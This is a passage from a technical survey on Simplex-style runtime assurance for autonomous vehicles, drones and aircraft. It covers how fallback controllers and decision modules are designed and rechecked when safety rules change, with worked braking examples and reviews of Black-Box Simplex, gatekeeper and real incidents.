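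Much recent work therefore tries to enlarge the set without weakening the proof. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing design methods for neither maximising the safe region nor setting a deadline for correcting a dangerous course. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) divides the operating conditions into cases and computes certified sets for them in advance. The decision module then uses the set that fits the current conditions, and it can choose among several fallbacks. In tests with a path-following robot, the module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

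### Which specification the fallback must satisfy

An ordinary Simplex design has one specification, but a switchover involves two, so engineers have to decide which of them the fallback's proof should cover.

The old fallback already has a proof, so keeping it takes no extra work. But when the vehicle's required margin rises from 2 m to 5 m, the old decision module intervenes too late. At 12 m/s, it leaves the main policy in control until the vehicle is 20 m from the obstacle, while the new rule requires full braking from 23 m. A faulty main policy could fail to brake over those 3 m, and the fallback would then stop the vehicle inside the 5 m margin.

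Shen and Wang (2025), in *Emergency-Brake Simplex*, study this problem for linear systems in general. If a new constraint cuts into the old fallback's ellipsoid, the old proof no longer guarantees safety. Designing a new fallback while the system runs is usually too slow, so Shen and Wang keep the fallback's control law and move its target, which also moves and resizes the ellipsoid. In the simplest case, the ellipsoid is a sphere centered on the new target, with the current state on its surface. The new target is acceptable if it is at least as far from every new limit as it is from the current state, because the sphere then crosses none of the limits.

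In simulations, moving the target was between a hundred and ten thousand times faster than redesigning the fallback. With a deadline of 1.5 seconds, moving the target succeeded in 49.44% of cases, while redesigning the fallback never did. Moving the target also requires the current state to satisfy the new constraints. Engineers who know that an amendment is coming would therefore do better to prepare the new fallback in advance.

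A fallback proved only against the new specification is enough when the amendment just tightens a limit, but it is unsafe when the amendment relaxes one. For example, if the margin falls from 5 m to 2 m, the new fallback may let the vehicle come as close as 2 m while the 5 m rule is still in force. Under the standard requirement described earlier, the old rule applies until the new one has started, and people near the vehicle may still be relying on it.

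A fallback that satisfies both specifications avoids this problem, but it has less room. Suppose scaffolding goes up on the left of the drone's corridor while space opens on the right. The old rule allowed −2 ≤ y ≤ 2, and the new one allows −1 ≤ y ≤ 3, so only −1 ≤ y ≤ 2 satisfies both. If the fallback still steers for the old centre line, y = 0, its ellipse can extend only 1 m to either side, and the permitted speed there falls from 3 m/s to 1.5 m/s. Moving the target to y = 0.5, the middle of the shared range, raises the permitted speed at the target to 2.25 m/s. This is still a quarter slower than before the switchover, but the fallback is safe under either rule.

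So the fallback must never do anything that the transition requirement prohibits at that moment. If the two rules are compatible, the simplest choice is a fallback that follows both.

In most cases, engineers should prove the fallback against the new specification before they try to prove the new main policy. There is much less to prove, because a fallback only has to obey prohibitions and its proof can ignore deliveries, patrols, fuel use and comfort. For the vehicle, the manoeuvre is full braking under either rule, so only one number in one inequality changes in the new proof. The result is also useful immediately. Once the system is inside the new certified set, the fallback and its decision module enforce the new safety rule whichever main policy is running, including the old one. This protection remains even if the proof of the new main policy takes months longer or fails.

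The old main policy may work badly in this arrangement, because it will keep attempting actions the new rule forbids and the decision module will keep interrupting it. The fallback also cannot finish the old policy's open duties, such as delivering a drone's packages when the fallback only makes the drone hover safely.

### When the old and new rules conflict

The advice to begin with the new specification applies only if the system can reach the new certified set without breaking the old rule. The patrol drone that has to cross from the left column of cells to the right cannot do this, and no fallback can satisfy both of its rules. A fallback that satisfies only the new rule has no valid starting state on the left, and the shortest route from cell 0 to the right column would take the drone straight into cell 1, where people may be working.

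Engineers have to start from the transition requirement, which allowed the drone to cross only between cells 4 and 5. Stopping and hovering is a good candidate for the fallback because it satisfies the old rule on the left, the corridor rule in the bottom row, and the new rule on the right. The proof has to show that the drone can always stop before it leaves the cells permitted at that moment. The decision module therefore needs the correct stage of the update, or it would enforce the wrong limits.

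Hovering keeps the drone safe but does not complete the update. If the main policy fails halfway across, the drone blocks both cells until somebody intervenes or its battery runs low. The fallback needs a second action, such as landing in cell 5, and the people who cleared that cell have to keep it clear until the drone lands.

The vehicle with a stopping gap of 3.5 m is a milder case. Its transition requirement already calls for full braking, which is the right fallback. But engineers can prove only that the vehicle will be able to reach the new certified set after it has stopped and reversed, so they should not claim that the fallback satisfies the new rule throughout.

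### Kinds of fallback

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) say in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that a fallback typically performs a simple halt or another safe operation from classical control engineering. These options depend on different assumptions.

| Fallback | What it relies on | Difficulty during a change of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Room to stop, and a place where standing still is harmless | The new rule may forbid that place |
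| Hold the present condition | Enough energy and working controls | Duties stay open and the update does not finish |
| Slow down | A danger that shrinks with speed | The system may still move towards a forbidden state |
| Return to the old policy | A state inside the old certified set | The proof covers only the old rule |
| Hand over to a person | Someone who is available, informed and quick enough | The person has to know which rule applies |

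Slowing down is often a good first step. If the vehicle slows from 12 m/s to 6 m/s, its braking distance falls from 18 m to 4.5 m. But if it continues at 6 m/s, it still reaches the obstacle, so it must take another action after slowing down.

Engineers know how the old policy behaves, and it is a suitable fallback when the new policy performs badly and the old rule is still in force, or when the old rule was at least as strict as the new one. Otherwise, the amendment has made the old policy inadequate. The old policy is also usually full-sized, which makes it much harder to re-verify than a braking manoeuvre, and it may share faulty code with its replacement.

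A person cannot rescue the vehicle in the running example. If they take two seconds to respond, it travels 24 m, and the obstacle is 21.5 m away. People are more useful after an automatic fallback has stabilized the situation, when they can decide questions that no proof can settle, such as whether to move a car parked behind the vehicle.

### A fallback for fighter pilots

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in the autumn of 2014, takes over from the main policy, a human pilot, when it predicts an imminent collision with the ground. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up.

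Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force has since credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These rescues are good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but they do not show how often the system intervenes needlessly or fails to prevent a crash.

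Auto GCAS works well partly because its specification hardly ever changes. The aircraft must not hit the ground, even when an air force changes its mission rules or tactics. A fallback with such a basic specification can stay in place through many changes of the main policy.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 sets out a similar division of labour. Its first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. The standard lets developers use a complex function that they cannot assure by conventional means if they surround it with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and assure these parts to a level that matches the hazard. That level can be very high. Hobbs and colleagues note that in commercial aviation, developers have to consider every failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A single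 aircraft would have to fly for over 114,000 years to log that many hours, so testing alone cannot establish such a figure for a complex policy.

### Two safe states that were not safe

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). In a recall report filed the following month, Cruise explained that the car's software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, and so had pulled the car out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

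Pulling over is a reasonable response to many minor crashes, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another one. But it is safe only if nobody is in front of the car or underneath it. The Cruise car could either stay put or pull over, and it chose using a wrong description of what had just happened. A proof that each manoeuvre is safe under its own conditions would not have prevented the injury. The software that checks those conditions is part of the decision module and needs the same scrutiny. After a collision, a car should have positive evidence that the space around and beneath it is clear before it moves.

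Stopping and waiting can fail too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars came to a halt at junctions and in traffic. Waymo suspended its service. The company explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

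A stationary car may be safe by itself but contribute to a dangerous or obstructive situation when hundreds of others stop in the same hour. There may also be too few staff to help them all. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars each need help once every two hours and each request takes half a minute. On average, between three and four people are busy. If a power cut makes every car ask once every three minutes, the same fleet needs more than 130 people. A safety case that treats the requests as independent would underestimate the staff needed, because one event can trigger all of them.

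A change of specification can trigger many fallbacks at once. If a whole fleet adopts the 5 m rule at the same instant, every vehicle with a stopping gap of less than 5 m is immediately outside its new certified set, and its fallback may act. Engineers therefore have to check what happens when many vehicles use the fallback simultaneously, as well as proving it safe for one.

### Faults that Simplex does not cover

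The spectators who sabotaged the pendulum could insert bugs only at the application level. This limit matters because the fallback and the decision module also depend on an operating system, a processor and sensors. Abdi and colleagues point out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main policy. If the operating system crashes and stops the fallback, the system is no longer safe.

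One way to recover from a software fault is to restart the whole computer. Many embedded computers can restart very quickly, so the physical system may not have time to become unsafe. The original software is stored in read-only memory, where a fault cannot alter it. If a critical task fails to finish on time, a hardware timer restarts the computer, which then reloads the software and repeats the interrupted tasks.

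The repeated work can cause a missed deadline. In one example from the paper, three tasks take 1, 2 and 4 units of time and recur every 3, 8 and 22 units. They normally meet every deadline, but a single restart just before time 10 makes one of them miss its deadline at time 22, even if the restart takes no time. Engineers therefore have to leave enough spare processor time for the repeated work. The method also assumes that a fault can stop the fallback from producing output but cannot corrupt that output, and that sensor readings stay correct.

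Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the fallback in separate virtual machines on one computer, isolated by a small program called a hypervisor. One virtual machine contains the neural network and its large operating system. The other contains the fallback, the monitor and the connections to the sensors and motors, so the fallback should keep working if the neural network's virtual machine crashes or suffers a cyberattack. The team tested the design on a pendulum and a rover.

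Physical damage can make the certified set itself wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) gives the example of a damaged wheel that increases the friction on a pendulum's cart. Its architecture adds a monitor that estimates how far the real system has departed from its model. The fallback takes over if this estimate exceeds a threshold or if the state is about to leave the certified set. The fallback is robust to a known range of departures from the model, and the paper proves that it keeps the damaged system's behaviour close to that of an ideal one.

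Making the fallback more robust shrinks the certified set. At 12 m/s and with the 5 m margin, a fallback designed to work even with worn brakes that supply only 3 m/s² must act 29 m from the obstacle instead of 23 m. It must do so even on vehicles whose brakes are perfect. RSimplex also needs known bounds on the damage and a minimum time between failures, and it assumes that no sensor or actuator fails.

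Faulty sensors remain a problem for all these designs if the main policy, the fallback and the decision module share them. Suppose the vehicle's distance sensor reads 3 m too long. The decision module switches to the fallback when the measured stopping gap falls to 5 m, the fallback brakes perfectly, and the vehicle stops 2 m from the obstacle, although the log shows 5 m. Restarting the computer would not help, because the software is working correctly. Engineers can give the decision module a second sensor of a different type. They can also add the largest plausible error to the margin. If the sensor is accurate to within 0.5 m, for example, the fallback would act at a measured stopping gap of 5.5 m. The larger margin covers only errors within the sensor's stated accuracy, so it would not cover the 3 m error.

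## Deciding when the fallback takes over and gives back control

A fallback can rescue a system only from inside the fallback's certified set. The main policy keeps acting between one check and the next, so a decision module that waits until the system reaches the edge of the set may intervene too late. It has to enforce this rule:

*The main policy may act only if every state it could reach before the next check is one from which the fallback still works.*

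### What a delay costs the braking vehicle

So far, the braking vehicle's decision module has worked without any delay. Suppose instead that it checks once every T seconds, and that the main policy can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, the main policy accelerates as hard as it can immediately after a check. Starting from speed v, the vehicle covers vT + T² metres before the next check and reaches a speed of v + 2T. It then needs (v + 2T)²/8 metres to stop. Under the 5 m rule, the main policy may therefore act only if

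x ≥ 5 + vT + T² + (v + 2T)²/8

The right-hand side equals 5 + v²/8 + 1.5T(v + T). The last term is the extra distance that the delay requires.

| Time between checks | Distance required at 12 m/s | Highest speed allowed at 23 m |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 23.0 m | 12.0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 24.8 m | 11.4 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 32.4 m | 9.2 m/s |

With checks every half second, a vehicle cruising harmlessly at 12 m/s may have to brake up to 9.4 m earlier than it would with no delay. If it brakes to a stop, it can end up more than 14 m from the obstacle, even though the rule requires only 5 m.

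Ignoring the delay is much worse. Suppose the decision module checks every half second but still uses the 23 m threshold. The vehicle passes a check at exactly 23 m and accelerates. At the next check it is 16.75 m from the obstacle and moving at 13 m/s. It needs 21.1 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at nearly 6 m/s even though the fallback brakes perfectly.

T has to include the interval between checks, the time the computer takes to decide, and the time the brakes take to respond.

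The decision module can recover some of the lost distance if it receives the command that the main policy will apply until the next check. With half a second between checks, a command to hold 12 m/s requires 29 m, while full braking requires only 23 m. It then has to reject only the commands that are dangerous from the current position.

### Three ways to apply the rule

The inequality above is a margin that engineers fix at design time, so the vehicle's computer only evaluates a formula. Jäger and colleagues' robot, described below, also relies on sets computed in advance. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such sets can be impossible to compute for complex systems with many variables, and that they may be much smaller than the largest safe set. The sets also have to be recomputed if the model or the surroundings change.

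A second method, reachability analysis during operation, computes all the states the system could reach from its present state. The computer starts with a region of states that covers the possible sensor error and uses the world model to project it forward, enlarging it to allow for disturbances. The main policy may act if the whole resulting region lies inside the fallback's certified set. Because the calculation uses current conditions, it can permit actions that a worst-case margin would forbid.

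The main difficulty is that the true region soon becomes an awkward curved shape. The computer encloses it in a simpler shape at each step, and the surplus accumulates, which engineers call the wrapping effect. After enough steps, the enclosure may include dangerous states that the system could never reach. More accurate shapes reduce the surplus but take longer to compute, and a result that arrives after the deadline is useless. The calculation can be very fast for simple dynamics, but nonlinear systems are much harder. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) reports about 2 ms on a laptop for seven robots that followed linear equations, with 28 state variables and a disturbance at every step.

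The third method simulates the main policy's next command followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and tests whether the system obeys its specification throughout and ends somewhere it can safely remain. Because it checks only this one plan, the method doesn't require knowing the whole certified set. Hobbs and colleagues note that this approach works better when the model or surroundings change, since engineers only have to update the simulation. But a longer manoeuvre makes the prediction more sensitive to noise.

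### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues use plan checking to remove the need for a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance. Both the main policy and the fallback may contain errors. The decision module always stores a plan that it has already checked, and each control step runs as follows:

1. The main policy proposes one command.
2. The fallback builds a plan that begins with this command and continues with its own recovery manoeuvre.
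3. The decision module checks the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise, the decision module keeps the stored plan.
4. The decision module sends the first command of the stored plan to the system and removes it from the plan. If only one command remains, it stays in the plan and repeats.
5. The system moves to its next state.

A plan is permanently safe if the system satisfies its specification at every step of the plan and continues to satisfy it forever as the last command repeats. For a vehicle, the last command can be to remain stationary.

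Suppose the braking vehicle is 30 m from the obstacle, moving at 12 m/s, and checks plans every half second. If the main policy proposes to accelerate, the resulting plan would stop the vehicle only 2.6 m from the obstacle, so the decision module rejects it. If the main policy proposes to hold speed, the vehicle would travel 6 m and then brake to a stop 6 m from the obstacle, so the decision module accepts. Half a second later, the vehicle is 24 m away and the stored plan is to brake. If the main policy proposes to hold speed again, the new plan would stop the vehicle at the obstacle, so the decision module rejects it and the vehicle brakes. The vehicle would also brake if the program that checks plans crashed or ran out of time, provided that the part that sends the stored commands still worked.

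The safety proof uses induction to show that the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state at every step. It shows that this holds at the start and that each step preserves it. At each step, the decision module either stores a new plan that has passed the check or continues with the old one. If it continues, the rest of the old plan is still permanently safe after the system has carried out the first command. The property therefore holds whatever the two controllers propose.

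The proof assumes that the decision module is correct, that its model covers the real system's behaviour, and that the system starts with a permanently safe plan. It does not guarantee that the main policy ever acts, since the proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the main policy keeps control at every step if its commands always leave a way to recover, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

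The researchers tested the design on simulated robots that start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. Both controllers choose commands by numerical optimisation, which the researchers cut short to make the controllers unreliable. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected a proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

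A harder test used simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, both designs were safe. The networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and so disturbed their routes less. With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

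These results confirm that two unreliable controllers can produce safe behaviour when the model is accurate. The simulations did not test an inaccurate model, and a margin of half a foot would leave almost no room for error in a real aircraft. Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Whenever a check took too long, the stored plan would keep the aircraft safe, but it would take control from the main policy.

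### Gatekeeper

Black-Box Simplex tests whether the fallback could take over after the main policy's next command. Sometimes the fallback would fail at that point but succeed later. For example, a car crossing a narrow bridge may be unable to pull over until it reaches the far end. Gatekeeper, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou introduced in 2023, also considers switching to the fallback at these later points.

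Agrawal and Panagou (2025) set out the theory in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*. The main policy supplies a trajectory for the next few seconds. Gatekeeper builds candidate trajectories that follow it for different lengths of time and then switch to a fallback manoeuvre. A candidate is valid if it obeys the specification until the manoeuvre ends and finishes in a backup set, a region where the fallback can keep the system forever. A finite simulation can therefore establish safety for all future time.

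The original version of gatekeeper commits to the valid candidate trajectory that follows the main policy for the longest time. If no new candidate is valid, the system continues on the trajectory it has already committed to. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) proves safety by considering these two cases, much as the proof for Black-Box Simplex does.

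Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare gatekeeper with Model Predictive Shielding, which tests only a switch at the next update. They prove that gatekeeper lets the main policy act in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does, because the next update is one of the switch times gatekeeper can try. In one simulation, a robot has to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot can shelter in a side pocket. With Model Predictive Shielding, the main policy was in control 55.3% of the time, but the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot sheltered once and then reached the goal, and the main policy was in control 87.5% of the time.

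Searching for a later switch doesn't have to take long. In the corridor, testing the candidates one after another took 10.86 ms on average, and testing them in parallel took 1.30 ms, about the same as Model Predictive Shielding. But gatekeeper relies on longer predictions. In the corridor, it checked up to 10 seconds of the main policy followed by 12 seconds of the fallback, which required predicting the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. Predicting that far ahead is reasonable for an obstacle on a fixed schedule but not for a pedestrian.

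Agrawal and Panagou also tested gatekeeper on simulated aircraft flying in formation through 24 danger zones. It kept every aircraft out of the zones, and neither of the two methods they compared it with did. It took 3.61 seconds of computing in total, compared with 302.65 seconds for full trajectory optimisation. Their version does not account for disturbances or collisions between the aircraft. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) allows for disturbances by surrounding the fallback trajectory with a tube. The fallback keeps the real system inside the tube, and the whole tube has to satisfy the specification.

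Gatekeeper's search has no benefit for the braking vehicle. The stopping gap cannot grow while the vehicle moves towards a fixed obstacle, so if switching at the next check is too late, any later switch will be too late too. The search helps when the situation may improve by itself, for example because an obstacle will move away.

### Giving control back

The takeover condition guarantees safety only until the next check. If the decision module also uses this condition to decide when to return control, the main policy may regain control in a state where the fallback must take over again almost immediately.

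Suppose the vehicle is 24.8 m from the obstacle at 12 m/s, just below the threshold for checks every 0.1 s. The main policy is braking at 3 m/s², which is too gentle, so the fallback takes over and brakes at 4 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the vehicle is slower and needs less room, so it passes the check and the main policy regains control. The main policy uses up the spare distance before the next check, and the fallback takes over again. The fallback takes over nine times in the first 2.5 seconds.

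Engineers call this rapid alternation chattering. Hobbs and colleagues note that it can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make a ride unpleasant. It can also make a system unstable, as it did with the swaying vehicle that had two steering policies.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, making the return condition stricter than the takeover condition. Suppose the main policy regains control only when the vehicle has 1 m more distance than the takeover rule requires. The fallback then brakes continuously from 12 m/s to 5.2 m/s before it returns control. From there, the main policy's gentle braking is enough to stop the vehicle outside the 5 m margin, so the fallback doesn't have to take over again. Engineers can also impose a minimum time between switches.

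If a software fault in the main policy caused the takeover, a larger margin will not fix it, and the same fault may cause another takeover as soon as control returns. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the takeover condition no longer applies, from latched systems, which wait for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision system on F-16s, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other systems wait for a person to assess the problem or restart the computer. After an unexplained takeover, waiting for a person is sensible if the fallback can keep the system safe in the meantime. This is usually possible for a parked vehicle, but not for an aircraft with limited fuel.

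### A driving robot with two fallbacks

Jäger and colleagues tested these rules on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of a path. It had two fallbacks, a slower one at 1 m/s that could recover from more states and one at 1.5 m/s that usually recovered faster. At each step, the decision module predicts where the main policy's command will take the robot. The main policy keeps control if that predicted state is in at least one fallback's certified set for the bends ahead. If it is in neither set, the fallback whose set most recently contained the predicted state takes over.

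During a recovery, the robot may switch from one fallback to another only if the new one has a shorter guaranteed recovery time, so it cannot alternate between them indefinitely. The main policy regains control once the robot has entered a smaller region around the path, defined by a Lyapunov function. Shrinking this region by 10% or 20% of its Lyapunov limit made no systematic difference. The team suggests that the large certified sets may already prevent chattering, but leaves the question open.

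The decision module checked every 0.05 s, but the team varied how far ahead it predicted. The table gives the robot's largest distance from the path, in metres, after the team deliberately introduced faults into the main policy. The simulation with wheel slip and the real-robot tests used circular tracks.

| Prediction | Ideal simulation | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
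| 0.05 s | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

When the simulation used the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray more than 11 m, because the certified sets did not account for effects such as wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer prediction compensated for these effects by making the fallback act earlier. With a half-second prediction, each fallback kept the real robot within the limit when used alone, but the robot exceeded the limit three times when the two were used together. Only the 0.75-second prediction kept it within the limit in every configuration.

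The team then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot along an urban test track. With a 0.6-second prediction, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path over three runs, and the fallbacks intervened about once per run. These results are encouraging, but the team found a suitable prediction time by experiment rather than proof, so it may not suit a different surface or a heavier load. Jäger and colleagues propose including the missing physical effects in the offline proof so that engineers need not tune the prediction time by hand.

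### How decision modules fail

A decision module can follow its rule correctly and still let the system become unsafe if its measurements are wrong, its model is inaccurate, or it misses its deadline. These failures leave different evidence in the logs, and some leave none unless engineers record additional data.

A sensor error can be the hardest fault to find. If the distance sensor always reads 3 m too long, the log looks normal. Comparing the change in distance with the vehicle's speed does not reveal the error, because a constant offset does not affect the change. The log therefore also needs the readings of a second sensor. A frozen or drifting sensor is easier to catch, because its readings soon disagree with the speed. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that signals keep arriving and that their values are plausible. Auto GCAS does not intervene if a system it depends on has failed,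 since a faulty navigation unit might otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. A driverless vehicle has no pilot to take over, so it needs a fallback that works without the failed sensor.

An error in the world model appears in the log as a repeated difference between predicted and measured states. Under full braking, the vehicle should lose 0.4 m/s every 0.1 s. If it loses only 0.3 m/s, its brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², and the threshold at 12 m/s with checks every 0.1 s should be 31.0 m instead of 24.8 m. Engineers should increase the margin immediately, then either repair the brakes or correct the model and recompute the certified set. A vehicle that rarely brakes hard will provide little evidence of this fault, so a scheduled brake test is useful.

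Timestamps show which checks missed their deadlines. If a check arrives after 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s, the vehicle needs 28.5 m at 12 m/s, so a decision module with the 24.8 m threshold leaves it unprotected between those distances. Engineers should investigate late checks even when no harm followed. Average check times can hide late checks. On Jäger and colleagues' robot, the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, although it still met the deadline. Engineers can make the check faster, increase T in the takeover rule, or store a plan that runs automatically when a check is late.

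Needless interventions are takeovers in situations the main policy would have handled safely. To find them, engineers can run the main policy in a simulator from the moment of takeover, although a wrong model can make the simulator's results wrong too. A takeover that lasts only one control period may also be needless. Jäger and colleagues traced one to an abrupt change in the path's estimated curvature when the navigation software replanned the route. Averaging the curvature over more points reduces such false alarms, but it can hide a sharp bend and delay a necessary takeover.

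Too many false alarms can lead operators to switch a fallback off, leaving the system unprotected. Hobbs and colleagues report that, according to one pilot, a single false activation of Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its developers therefore measured when pilots diving towards the ground felt that a recovery had to begin. They set a limit of 1.5 seconds, so an intervention does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would clear the ground. For other systems, engineers can reduce needless interventions with more frequent checks, better sensors, a larger certified set or gatekeeper's search for a later switch. Lowering the threshold would also reduce them, but it would remove protection that the proof depends on.

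### What to recompute when the specification changes

A decision module detects only the violations that its rule describes. Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that received faulty high-level commands while it had to visit checkpoints and avoid restricted areas on a limited fuel budget (*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*). A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission violations, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. The rate was still 44% with a monitor that checked the mission rules only against the current state, because it often intervened too late. With a monitor that also checked predicted future states, the rate rose to 73%. So if an amendment adds a no-go area, engineers have to add that area to the decision module's rule and have the module check predicted states against it.

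How much they have to recompute depends on the method:

- **Margin fixed at design time:** Engineers recompute the fallback's certified set and the takeover threshold. This is trivial for the vehicle, but for Jäger and colleagues' robot, the offline computation took about 100 minutes for each fallback configuration, so the 24 configurations they tried would take about 40 hours one after another.
- **Reachability in operation:** The model of how the system moves stays the same, but engineers replace the forbidden states and recompute the certified set in which the predicted region has to lie.
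- **Plan checking:** Engineers change the test for each state along the plan and check again that the system can stay where the plan ends. The decision module also has to recheck the plan it has stored, because that plan passed under the old rule.

The condition for returning control also needs rechecking, because a region that was comfortably safe under the old rule may lie partly outside the new certified set. Sensor tolerances and the time between checks can stay the same unless the hardware or software has also changed.

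Rechecking the stored plan matters most when no plan can satisfy the new rule yet. For the vehicle with a stopping gap of 3.5 m, the stored plan and every alternative fail the 5 m test. The safety proof for Black-Box Simplex no longer applies, because it assumes a permanently safe plan at the start. A decision module that kept following the stored plan would stop the vehicle at 3.5 m and then reject every attempt to back away.

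The decision module therefore has to check plans against the transition requirement until the new rule starts, which lets it accept a plan to brake and reverse. Once the vehicle reaches 5 m, staying stopped is a permanently safe plan under the new rule, and the module can start enforcing that rule.

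## What to run while the new policy's proof is incomplete

Proving the new policy safe may take months longer than preparing the new fallback and decision module. Until the proof is finished, engineers can keep the old policy, restrict it to the new rule, run only the fallback, or run the new policy behind a decision module or shield. Any safety guarantee during this period has to come from a component whose proof is complete, because the new policy may fail in a case its proof doesn't yet cover, even if only one such case remains.

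### The four choices

If the old policy keeps running unchanged, the system still meets the old specification, including any duties the old proof covers, from any state in the policy's certified set. The only loss is the new freedom if the amendment relaxes a limit, but if it tightens one after an accident, the vehicle may go on doing what caused the accident. Engineers should choose this option when the old rule is at least as strict as the new one. Otherwise, someone with the authority has to accept the old risk for a stated time.

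Restricting the old policy means leaving it in control while the new fallback and decision module enforce the new safety rule. The system keeps the new rule if it starts in the new fallback's certified set. Performance suffers, however. At 12 m/s, the old policy starts braking 20 m from the obstacle, but a decision module that checks every 0.1 s intervenes at 24.8 m, so the fallback makes every stop from that speed, at full braking. Any proof that the old policy eventually completes its deliveries also no longer applies, because the decision module overrides some of the policy's actions. This option works well if the old policy rarely comes near the new limit. It does not work for the patrol drone, whose old route lies entirely inside the new no-fly zone.

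Running only the fallback gives the simplest guarantee. The system meets the fallback's specification from any state in the fallback's certified set, without relying on a decision module to choose correctly. But it stops nearly all useful work, and some systems cannot wait. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes an artificial pancreas whose fallback switches the insulin pump off. This guards against dangerously low blood sugar, since the device cannot remove insulin once it has delivered it. But a patient with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. Running only the fallback is the right choice when engineers distrust the main policy or the decision module and the system can safely wait.

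Running the new policy behind the decision module gives the same safety guarantee as restricting the old policy, because the same fallback and decision module provide it. It may also perform much better. Suppose the new policy brakes at 2 m/s² and aims to stop 6 m from the obstacle. At 12 m/s it starts braking 42 m away, and the decision module never has to intervene. But nobody has yet proved that the new policy will finish its deliveries, and if it is poor, the fallback will be in control much of the time. This option guarantees nothing until the proofs of the fallback and decision module are complete. Once they are complete and tests show that the new policy works well, it is the best option.

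A switchover can use several of these options in turn. After an accident, engineers might run only the fallback for a day while they finish the new decision module. They could then run the old policy behind that module for a month while they test the new policy, and finally run the new policy behind the module until the policy's proof is complete.

### Replacing the policy behind a gate

If safety comes from the fallback and the decision module, engineers should be able to retrain or replace the main policy as often as they like. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is true. The paper is a draft (version 0.5) and supports its claims with proofs and small examples but no experiments. It uses "gate" for the component that permits or rejects proposed actions, and its results apply to any source of proposals, including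 a language model that plans a robot's actions.

An action is viable if it keeps the rule and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. Wan and colleagues set four conditions for a guarantee that does not depend on the policy:

- Before each decision, the gate produces a set of permitted actions, and engineers know a limit on the probability that this set contains any action that is not viable.
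- The policy has no way to control the system except through the gate.
- Nothing unverified that the policy reports can weaken the gate's check. For example, the gate must not waive a check because the policy reports high confidence, since a bad policy could always report high confidence.
- Engineers have verified the fallback in advance, and they know a limit on the probability that this verification does not hold in operation.

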